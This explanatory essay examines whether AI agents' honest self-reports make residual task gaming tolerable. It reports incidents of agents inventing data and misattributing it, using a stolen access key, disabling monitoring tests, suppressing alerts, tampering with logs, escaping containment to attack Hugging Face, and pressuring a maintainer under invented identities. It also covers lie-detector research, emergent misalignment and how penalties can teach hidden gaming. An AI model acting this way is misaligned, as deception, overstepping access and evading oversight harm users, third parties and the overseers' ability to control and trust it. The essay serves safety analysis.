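In September 2026, OpenAI disclosed six incidents, all involving unreleased research models or training runs. In one of them, an agent searching for company earnings figures found someone else's access key online and used it without permission. When it still couldn't get the figures, it made them up, according to *“Not solved”: OpenAI discloses six new model incidents* (Constantin, 2026). Mediafax adds that the model claimed the invented figures came from the website the user had asked for, and that OpenAI discovered the main incident ten days after it happened.

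Another incident shows how a false report can begin well before the agent writes it. An agent that runs out of room in its context window during a long task writes a summary of its progress and continues from that summary. During the training of GPT-5.6 Sol, some of these summaries contained instructions to hide mistakes and invent missing data. *OpenAI discloses six new AI misalignment incidents of 'rogue' behaviour* (Martin, 2026) describes notes with instructions to conceal mismatches between versions of source material. Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI reveals six new cases of AI misbehavior, vows transparency* reports that, according to OpenAI, the model often followed the instructions to hide mistakes.

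This creates a problem for honesty training that targets the final report. By the time the agent writes that report, the summary may be its only account of the earlier work. If the summary lists invented figures as findings, the agent will sincerely repeat them, and training it to be candid in the report won't correct them. If the summary contains an instruction to keep quiet about a known mistake, the agent can be honest only by disobeying it, as in the tests by Li and colleagues. Developers would probably need to score the summaries for honesty as well as the reports. I don't know of any published experiment that does this.

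Mediafax reports that OpenAI detected such behaviour in 2.15% of the monitored summaries from training GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.27% of those from training GPT-6 Astra, about an eightfold drop. A long task can need many summaries, so the share of long tasks affected could be higher. The figures also come from training and may not match ordinary use. OpenAI says that the six incidents are individual cases and don't show how common the behaviour is.

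### Statements nobody can check

Some statements in an agent's report can't be checked against the trajectory. For example, the agent may say that it believed a test was out of date, or that it didn't realise a file mattered. A user who doubts such a claim can only try to work out whether the agent is lying, and the tools for that are still weak.

Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, tried to train models to detect their own lies. They collected about 200,000 labelled examples from open models in 12 settings. To find lies, they asked a model the same question neutrally and then under pressure, for example by giving it the role of a company spokesperson. If the answers conflicted, GPT-5 reviewed the case and removed the doubtful ones. This review changed about a quarter of the labels, so lies were hard to tell from confusion even with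 careful labelling.

They then fine-tuned models from Google's Gemma 3 family to answer "Did you lie?", training on half the types of lie and testing on the other half. On the types of lie used in training, the AUROC score, on which guessing gives 0.5, rose from 0.60 to 0.95. On the others it stayed at about 0.70 to 0.75, hardly better than asking a model without this training. Adding more types of lie to the training data didn't help. The fine-tuned models seem to have learned to recognize particular kinds of lie. For example, training on one kind of pretended inability helped with another kind, but training on factual lies didn't help with lies told in a role.

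Hopkins and colleagues suggest that a model may sometimes lack access to the reason for its own answer. In one setting, earlier examples had taught the model that an option marked with a star was correct. The model then chose a starred wrong answer and justified it from the content of the question. The process that produced the justification may have had no information about the star's influence. If so, the model was not hiding its reason, and training it to be honest about its reasons would at best teach it to guess.

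Larger models did much better without fine-tuning, and Qwen3-235B scored 0.98 to 0.99 with simple prompts. But in some settings the prompt openly told the model to lie, which makes the lie easy to spot. The researchers also didn't test gaming, so the result is weak evidence about whether the same model would recognise a false claim of success after a long coding task. Models were generally better at judging a transcript of "the AI" than at answering whether they had lied themselves. Wang and colleagues found something similar, which suggests that developers should give the transcript to a separate reviewer, which could be another copy of the same model.

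All these experiments assume that the test models are lying. *Did you lie?*, by researchers at AISI, questions this assumption. A model fine-tuned to say that the sky is green may have come to believe it or may say it by reflex, and neither would be a lie. The researchers surveyed seven families of test models and found limited evidence that the models believed the opposite of what they said. They also found that Llama 3.3 70B, the most widely used base for such models, was unreliable at reporting on itself. Dietz and colleagues tested their adapter on a model built from Llama 3.3 70B.

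This makes earlier results hard to interpret. If a detector misses a model's false statements, the detector may be bad, or the model may not have been lying. If it catches them, it may be detecting something that merely correlates with lying in that set-up.

To get around this, the AISI researchers trained 13 models whose answers denied things that their written reasoning showed they believed. One had learned that the user was a woman. It used feminine endings when translating her sentence into French, and its reasoning gave her gender as the reason. When asked directly, it denied having any information about her gender.

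The researchers then tested four detectors, scoring each by the average of the share of lies it caught and the share of true statements it cleared (guessing scores 0.5). Three used the model's internal activations or the probabilities it gave to particular words. They scored 0.81 to 0.85 when a prompt told the model to lie, but only 0.50 to 0.65 on models that had learned to lie through training. The fourth, a judge that read the model's written reasoning, scored 0.82 on the trained models, partly because the researchers had selected models whose reasoning revealed the lie.

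A detector with a score of 0.65 is of little use for checking individual reports. Suppose that 50 of an agent's 1,000 reports contain a lie, and the detector correctly classifies 65% of the lies and 65% of the honest reports. It would flag about 33 of the lies and about 333 of the honest reports, so only about one flag in eleven would be correct.

Tests like these are also limited because researchers can show that a model believes the opposite of what it says only if the belief comes out in some setting. They therefore can't build a verified example of a model that never reveals what it believes, which is the kind of model a developer would most want a detector to work on. The researchers conclude that current detectors can't support confident claims about what a model believes, but may still be useful alongside other auditing methods.

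### What outside records can and cannot replace

A developer can check an agent's statements about its actions against records, without having to trust the agent or detect its lies. Tool logs show which files it opened and which commands it ran, and a code project's history shows what it changed. OpenAI says it monitors the full trajectories of GPT-6 Astra and similar models in internal use, including their written reasoning. In the October case, the code changes would have given the programmer better evidence than asking the agent a second question.

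Such a record is only useful if the agent can't alter it, if it covers everything the agent sets in motion, and if somebody looks at it. OpenAI's October disclosure includes a failure of each kind:

- The Astra agent's changes also replaced a test that guaranteed monitoring with one that required the monitor to be absent. Anyone relying on that test would have learned the wrong thing.
- In several other cases, OpenAI was monitoring the agent but not the software that the agent launched.
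- In the Slack case, the monitor kept recording its findings, but the agent had suppressed the alerts that should have reached a person.

OpenAI has since told its automatic reviewer of coding agents' actions to block attempts to disable monitoring. It also plans to require a documented case for how it will monitor each type of workload, and to shut down workloads that don't meet this requirement.

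A complete and secure record still needs interpretation. According to The Decoder, METR's estimate of how long a task GPT-5.6 Sol could complete was 11 hours or 270 hours, depending on how METR counted the cheating. AISI has people review transcripts by hand to make sure that cheating has not inflated its published capability results, which it says slows down its evaluations.

Records also don't show whether the work is right. Mehta could not have said that GPT-5's patches failed without the tests that came with each task, and points out that teams using agents in practice rarely have a trustworthy test for each fix. A log may show that an agent read every file in a security audit without showing that it understood them.

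The agent's written reasoning is the part of the record closest to what it believed, but it is often incomplete. In AISI's tests, models often didn't reason about their cheating at all. Claude Opus 4.7 rarely wrote any reasoning for the action that AISI classified as cheating, because it decides how much reasoning each step needs.

An honest self-report is still worth having alongside good records. Nobody has time to read every trajectory closely, and an agent that points to its own doubtful steps saves the reader most of the search. The agent may also be the only source for a judgement it didn't write down. But when an agent admits nothing, a developer can't take that as evidence that nothing went wrong, and the same may become true of records that show no problems. METR found it somewhat reassuring that GPT-5.6 Sol's misbehaviour was so obvious, because more serious problems would probably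 have shown up too. METR said it could become more worried if later models showed far fewer such tendencies, because those models might have learned to avoid detection.

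## Whether honest reporting makes remaining gaming tolerable

Most of the training described so far does little to stop gaming. A model trained to confess is still rewarded for gaming a task, and agents that learned to report hidden tasks still carried them out. OpenAI says that confessions "do not prevent bad behavior; they surface it". A developer may therefore end up with an agent that still games some tasks but usually admits it, and must then decide whether that is acceptable.

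### The case for tolerating it

A disclosed shortcut does much less damage than a hidden one. Suppose an agent can't fix a bug, so it writes the expected output into the code and says so. The user can discard the patch, rerun the task with that shortcut forbidden, or fix the bug by hand. This takes some time, but without the disclosure the user would have shipped the bug. Software teams already accept something similar when a programmer leaves a clearly labeled placeholder in the code, which deceives no one.

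Honest reports also help developers find faults in training tasks. Gaming in training usually depends on such a fault, for example a test that a wrong solution can pass, and a model that explains how it passed reveals the fault. If developers asked for confessions throughout training, as Barak and colleagues propose, the reports could expose faults that nobody had suspected. One reader of their post pointed out that repairing the faulty tasks might also prevent some of the misconduct that confessions miss.

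Wang and colleagues go further and imagine a "truth serum" that turns any model into a version that says only what it believes. A developer could release the honest version. If the treatment had side effects, such as making the model refuse to write fiction, the developer could instead keep the honest version in-house and use it to audit the original before release. It would have the same knowledge as the original, including which of the original's answers were tricks. More speculatively, they suggest that its judgements could help set the original's rewards during training, which is riskier. No such serum exists yet, since their best methods still left models lying in about a third of cases.

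OpenAI's position is more modest. It treats confessions as one of several layers of protection, alongside monitors that read the model's reasoning and training on which instructions take priority, so no layer has to be reliable alone. If an agent confesses 90% of its shortcuts and a monitor catches half of the rest, 95% are detected. This assumes the monitor catches unconfessed shortcuts as often as others, which is doubtful because a shortcut that looks legitimate to the agent may also look legitimate to a monitor built on a similar model.

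### A thousand tasks

Suppose an agent attempts 1,000 tasks and games 50 of them (5%). It admits 45 of those shortcuts (90% recall) and wrongly reports a shortcut in 19 of the 950 tasks it did properly (a 2% false alarm rate). Of the 936 results it doesn't flag, 5 are gamed, or about 0.5%.

If the agent games 40% of its tasks instead, 40 of the 628 unflagged results are gamed, or 6.4%. Another 360 tasks are flagged and left undone. The table shows other combinations, and all the numbers are illustrative.

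| Gaming rate | Recall | False alarms | Unflagged results | Gamed, among the unflagged | Flagged results | Gamed, among the flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 90% | 2% | 936 | 5 (0.5%) | 64 | 45 (70%) |
| 40% | 90% | 2% | 628 | 40 (6.4%) | 372 | 360 (97%) |
| 5% | 50% | 2% | 956 | 25 (2.6%) | 44 | 25 (57%) |
| 40% | 99% | 2% | 592 | 4 (0.7%) | 408 | 396 (97%) |
| 5% | 74% | 20% | 773 | 13 (1.7%) | 227 | 37 (16%) |
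| 40% | 74% | 20% | 584 | 104 (17.8%) | 416 | 296 (71%) |

The general rule is easiest to state in odds. If *g* is the gaming rate, *R* the recall and *f* the false-alarm rate, then

odds that an unflagged result is gamed = *g*/(1 − *g*) × (1 − *R*)/(1 − *f*)

With 90% recall and 2% false alarms, the second factor is about 0.1, so honest reporting cuts the odds that an unreported output was gamed roughly tenfold, whatever the gaming rate. If gaming is common, the remaining odds can still be too high.

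The gaming rate matters most. If an agent games 5% of its tasks and admits only half of its shortcuts, 2.6% of its unflagged results are gamed. If it games 40% and admits nine in ten, the share is 6.4%. Better reporting can make the unflagged results trustworthy, but the gamed tasks still need to be done. If the second agent admitted 99% of its shortcuts, the user could rely on nearly every unflagged result but would still have to get almost 400 of every 1,000 tasks done some other way.

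The last two rows are closer to the second-hand figures given earlier for OpenAI's confessions. Those figures come from different tests, so the rows are only a rough guide.

### Harm that comes before the report

The example assumes that a gamed task does no damage until somebody relies on the result. Some shortcuts do damage at once. Let *H* be the harm an agent does while gaming a task and *W* the harm that follows when someone trusts the gamed result. If handling a flagged result costs nothing, the average loss per task is

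*g* × [*H* + (1 − *R*) × *W*]

A report at the end of the task reduces only the second term. At 5% gaming and 90% recall, with *W* = 100 and *H* = 0, honest reporting cuts the average loss from 5 to 0.5. If *H* is also 100, the loss falls only from 10 to 5.5.

In July 2026, models that OpenAI was testing did this kind of damage to another company. They escaped OpenAI's control and attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) calls the attack a multi-day hack that the agents coordinated on a message board nobody had approved. Greenblatt (2026), one of the three investigators, writes in a post of the same title that about 1,200 agents in separate sandboxes used the board. Within four hours they had found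 a universal cheat for their test, ExploitGym. They then spent days trying to get the scorer to accept cheats, and tried to tamper with logs. An honest report at the end would have come days after the damage to Hugging Face.

AISI found something similar that month in its own tests, which its *Incident Report* describes. In 10 of 122 runs of hacking challenges by seven models, agents took 19 actions outside the test against real people or organisations. Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and GPT-5.6 Sol took 2. In the worst case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers and invented identities to pressure one of them into approving the code. When someone challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered starting again under a new name. The maintainer refused the code,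 and AISI has found no evidence of real-world harm.

AISI learned of this on 28 July, three days after the behaviour began, from a general security alert about unusual network traffic. It had no monitoring built to watch the tests as they ran. It stopped all the runs within an hour of the alert, but says the margin between failure and success was narrow in several cases.

Both cases come from tests of hacking ability, and AISI had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the developers' safety filters. In some runs, a faulty prompt also led the agent to believe that it couldn't solve the task within the rules. In *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests*, Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute said that an AI system asked to hack will hack. She thinks talk of agents "going rogue" obscures the human decisions that made the incident possible.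 Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, was more worried. He pointed out that AI companies have very large financial incentives to prevent such behaviour and still can't.

Mitchell's point suggests a reasonable reply to the objection, which is that a developer who lets an agent game tasks should not also give it access to anything it could damage. AISI similarly writes that containment shouldn't depend on a model choosing not to test its limits, and it is adding tighter network controls and live monitoring. Reports made during the task, like the alarm tool that Lee and colleagues trained agents to call, could also shorten the delay. But it is risky to rely on any kind of self-report from an agent that rewrites its own history when challenged. If Hobbhahn is right that the behaviour is hard to remove, the restrictions will have to stay for some time.

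### Gaming that spreads into other misconduct

Another objection is that learning to game tasks can make a model misbehave in other ways. The main evidence comes from a November 2025 study by MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic, which Jose and Stastny (2026) summarise in *Shallow Beliefs*. In that study, models trained by reinforcement learning on coding tasks learned to game the tasks, and then also began to reason about harmful goals, cooperate with malicious actors and sabotage safety research. Researchers call this kind of spread emergent misalignment.

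When the training prompt said that gaming was acceptable, the models still gamed the tasks, but the gaming mostly did not spread to wider misconduct. Researchers call this technique inoculation prompting. One interpretation is that a model trained to do something it regards as wrong comes to act like an assistant that does wrong things in general, whereas using a trick the prompt permits implies nothing about its character.

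This objection is a particular problem for honest reporting because the wider misconduct included attempts to subvert oversight, and self-reports are a form of oversight. A developer who tolerates gaming throughout training because the model admits it might weaken the honesty they are relying on. Nobody seems to have published a test of whether rewarding admissions prevents the spread. Confession training teaches a model that it won't be penalized for admitting a trick, which is not quite the same as teaching it that the trick is allowed.

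Jose and Stastny reproduced the main result with Llama 3.3 70B on 103 coding problems whose tests they had deliberately made incorrect. The model could pass by ending the program before the tests ran or by hard-coding the expected answers. They averaged ten measures of misalignment, including whether the model would blackmail someone to stop a new monitoring system. Models that learned to game scored 0.25 to 0.36 across training runs. Models trained with a permissive prompt scored about the same as models that had never learned to game.

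They then tried to give the model the permissive attitude before reinforcement learning by training it on about 56,000 invented documents arguing that gaming helps developers find and fix weaknesses in their tests. The model appeared to accept this. It spoke well of gaming, defended the view in debate and rated its own gamed answers more favourably. After learning to game, however, it scored 0.37 to 0.55, worse than every run without the documents. A general message that gaming is welcome as long as developers learn from it, which is roughly the message of a tolerant policy, may therefore backfire. The model's statements about gaming were also a poor guide to its behaviour after further training.

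There are also doubts about the permissive prompt. Jose and Stastny note that Golechha and colleagues found no measurable benefit from it in the models they tested. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) found that this kind of prompt can hide the problem. They fine-tuned models on bad behaviour, such as writing insecure code, with prompts that made the behaviour acceptable. The models then behaved well on standard tests but badly when a prompt resembled the one used in training, even if it had the opposite meaning.

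Diluting the bad examples had a similar effect. When 20% of the training data was insecure code and the rest was ordinary helpful chat, GPT-4o gave almost no misaligned answers to standard questions. With a system prompt to format its answers like code, it gave misaligned answers 22% of the time. Training data with only 5% insecure code still produced some misalignment of this kind. A low gaming rate in training therefore does not rule out broader misalignment, and a developer who tests only with ordinary chat questions may miss it.

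Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned models on a small scale, mostly on examples the models had not generated themselves. The effect was weaker but persisted when the model learned from its own outputs or when the data included reasoning. Those conditions are closer to real reinforcement learning, where Anthropic has used permissive prompts, so the technique may well work better there than these experiments suggest.

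The objection is also much weaker for a finished model, since gaming can't change a model that is no longer being trained. But *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* predicts that companies will probably start training on real user traffic, partly to fix the problems it describes. Users write the prompts in that traffic, so a developer could add the permission only after the model had answered without it. Greenblatt expects the technique to work less well on such answers.

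### Admissions that nobody reads

An admission is useful only if somebody acts on it. No study seems to have measured whether people stop reading an agent's admissions when they see many of them, but they plausibly could. In the first row of the table, 70% of the flagged results are gamed. In the fifth row, where the false-alarm rate is 20%, only 16% are, and a reader might understandably stop checking. Flags also become less reliable as the agent games less. If it games 1% of 1,000 tasks, with 90% recall and a 2% false-alarm rate, it flags about 29 results, of which only 9 are gamed.

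Suppose an agent games 40% of 1,000 results and flags 90% of the gamed ones, but readers ignore half the flags. They then accept 180 gamed results that the agent admitted, plus the 40 it hid. About 27% of the results they accept are gamed, compared with 6.4% if they had read every flag.

The closest thing to direct evidence comes from Greenblatt's use of Claude. He had several agents work separately on improving a score, then asked another to merge their approaches and describe the differences. One approach was blatantly cheating. A careful reader could have worked this out from the summary, but the agent didn't point it out, and he wasted time merging the cheat with the other approaches and tuning it. He also describes agents that listed a skipped part of the task as a limitation, worded so that nobody would realise they had skipped it. A strict grader might count both the summary and the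 list as disclosures.

Developers can have the agent record each admission in a fixed field, and have software hold back the result until someone has dealt with the admission, so that no one has to search a long report for it. A second model can sort the flags, although Greenblatt found that AI reviewers were often too willing to believe the write-up they were checking. None of this makes people better at judging the flags they read. If most are false, a person who must clear 200 of them may start approving them without looking.

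### Work that is hard to check

The table applies a single recall figure to every task. Real recall probably varies by task, and an average can hide the variation. Suppose an agent does 900 tasks that are easy to check and 100 that are hard, and games 10% of each. If it admits 99% of its shortcuts on the easy tasks and 10% on the hard ones, overall recall is still 90%. Among the results it doesn't flag, about 1 in 900 is gamed on the easy tasks and about 1 in 11 on the hard ones. A developer who measures recall mainly on easy tasks, where the right answer is known, will see only the 1 in 900 rate.

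Greenblatt observes that agents oversell most on hard-to-check work, which gives some reason to expect this pattern. He also almost never sees an agent volunteer that it may have done a poor job. He expects future highly capable agents to produce sloppy work that looks good, and they may not know that it is sloppy. If they don't know, more honesty would not help much.

He thinks this matters most in AI safety research. He believes people will soon have to hand most of that research to AI systems, including judging whether the next generation is safe. That work is open-ended, experts disagree about it, and an error could carry over into every later generation. He concludes that handing it to agents like the current ones would be unsafe.

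He also considers whether direct questions and separate reviewers could solve the problem, since both are usually accurate. On the tasks with the worst problems, a mix of prompts and checks he designed for the specific fault solved about 80% of one part of the problem and 50% of another. Designing them took his own judgement, and he thinks a general-purpose version would work less well. Checks also become less useful once agents work to satisfy them. When an automated system ran its own regular reviews to decide what to do next, later reviewers seemed to judge that project somewhat less well.

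Greenblatt therefore concludes that honest reporting does not make the remaining gaming tolerable, at least for this kind of work, because people need the agent to do good work, not only to tell them when the work is bad. He adds that an agent that skips part of a task without a good reason is misbehaving even if it says so. An unreliable agent also adds risk indirectly, because people may need a more capable, and therefore riskier, model to get the same amount of useful work. The flagged tasks in the example contribute to this risk, though they looked like only an inconvenience.

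These are one user's impressions, and he expects much of the behaviour to fade, except in work that is very hard to check. That is also the work where developers are least able to measure whether the agent reports honestly.

A developer can respond by relying on self-reports only for kinds of task on which someone has measured their recall. Planting faults makes that measurement possible for some hard tasks, as Smyth and colleagues showed with file reviews, but it doesn't help when nobody knows what a fault would look like.

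### What happens when admissions cost reward

A developer who reads an admission of gaming will naturally want to train the model not to game again, but this can undo the honesty. In the coding example from the section on confessions, the developer might add the reward for the answer to the reward for the confession, and cancel the answer's reward whenever the model admits gaming.

| What the model does | Total, if admissions cost nothing | Total, if an admission cancels the reward for gaming |
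|---|---|---|
| Attempts a proper solution and reports accurately | 0.1 + 0.9 = 1.0 | 0.1 + 0.9 = 1.0 |
| Games the test and admits it | 0.5 + 0.9 = 1.4 | 0 + 0.9 = 0.9 |
| Games the test and denies it | 0.5 + 0.5 = 1.0 | 0.5 + 0.5 = 1.0 |

Admitting the trick has gone from the best choice to the worst, but the developer could change that by giving honesty more weight. If the confession counts *h* times as much, admitting beats denying when 0.9*h* is greater than 0.5 + 0.5*h*, or *h* is above 1.25. At *h* = 2, a proper attempt scores 1.9, admitting a trick 1.8 and denying one 1.5. So penalties and honesty are compatible if the confession's judge is good enough. But if the judge accepts 80% of false denials, *h* has to be above 5, and the required weight grows without limit as the model gets better at fooling the judge.

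OpenAI's separate scoring avoids this only as long as an admission has no effect on the answer's reward. If a developer kept separate scores but lowered the answer's reward after an admission, honesty would not lower the confession's score, but training would shift the model's answers towards tricks it doesn't confess.

Suppose a model games 50 tasks. On 40 it uses a kind of shortcut it always confesses, and on 10 a kind it confesses half the time, so it admits 45 and hides 5. Now suppose the penalty outweighs the reward from the first kind, so the model stops gaming 20 of those 40 tasks and uses the second kind on the other 20. It now games 30 tasks, admits 15 and hides 15. The developer sees admissions fall by two thirds, but hidden gaming has tripled.

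No one appears to have published an experiment that penalises confessions, so this remains an argument from incentives. The nearest evidence concerns written reasoning, where penalising models for stating an intention to cheat has taught them to conceal it. The speculative use of Wang and colleagues' truth serum carries the same risk, because if the honest version's verdicts set the original's rewards, the original learns to avoid whatever the honest version notices. The researchers say a lie detector would have to be robust enough for models to be trained against it safely.

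Selecting for unflagged results can have the same effect without any training. Suppose the user reruns the 360 gamed tasks that the agent flagged in the 40% example until they come back without an admission. The agent probably finds these tasks hard to do honestly, so say it games 80% of them on the second try. About 100 of the 360 would come back unflagged, and 29 of those would be gamed. The agent is no less honest than before, but the user has collected the cases it failed to admit.

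The table compares the ways a developer or user might respond to an admission.

| Response to an admission | Does it favour hidden gaming? |
|---|---|
| Repair the faulty training task | No. The trick stops paying, whether or not the model admits it |
| Count admissions to find where gaming is common | No, unless someone sets a target for the count |
| Reject the result and give the task to a person | No, if the rejection never reaches training |
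| Rerun the task until no admission appears | Yes, by selecting results |
| Release the model version with the fewest admissions | Yes, by selecting versions that hide more, as well as those that game less |
| Leave the attempt out of training | Yes, somewhat. Gamed attempts that the model denies still earn reward |
| Cancel the attempt's reward | Yes, unless the judge of the confession is very good |

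Repairing the task is the best of these. It reduces the rate of gaming, which was the most important number in the example, without penalizing individual admissions. It works only for repairable faults, such as a test that accepts a wrong answer. If a task is hard to grade because experts disagree about what good work looks like, there may be nothing to repair.

Choosing between model versions is harder to avoid, because developers must choose somehow. Greenblatt makes the broader point that companies favour training methods that produce models that behave well in use, and that this can also favour models that game their training without showing it elsewhere. A developer can reduce the problem by comparing versions on tasks where it already knows which results are gamed, and by looking at gaming and recall separately.

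### When tolerance is reasonable

Tolerating some gaming from an agent that reports honestly seems reasonable when all of these hold:

1. The agent can't do serious or lasting damage before someone reads its report.
2. It games few enough tasks that people can redo the flagged ones.
3. Someone has measured its recall and false alarms on the same kind of task, using faults they knew about independently.
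4. A flagged result goes no further until a person or a reliable program has dealt with it.
5. Admissions don't lower the agent's reward, and nobody chooses results or model versions by how few admissions they contain.
6. The model is not learning from the gamed attempts, or its developer has checked for wider misconduct, including in tasks that resemble the training.

The thresholds in the second and third conditions depend on how much harm an undetected failure would do. A 0.5% rate of undetected failures might be acceptable for draft product descriptions but not for drug doses.

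Translating 1,000 small functions from one programming language to another could meet all six. The agent works on a copy of the code with no internet access, and the company uses a finished model without sending anything back for training. Because the old functions still exist, the company can compare old and new on many inputs. Thorough comparison is slow, so the company does it for a sample, which also lets it estimate recall. If the agent games 5% of the functions and reports at the rates in the first row of the table, a programmer reviews 64 flagged functions. About 5 gamed functions remain among the other 936, and ordinary testing before release should find some of those.

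A long, unsupervised research project on whether a new training method makes models safer would fail most of the conditions. The company can't measure recall if it doesn't know which of the agent's arguments are wrong. It may use the conclusions to train its next model long before anyone discovers a mistake. A flag helps little when the doubtful step is a matter of judgement, and a reviewer may find the write-up convincing. The agent's admissions would still show the company where to look first, but experts would also have to examine the parts where the agent admitted nothing.
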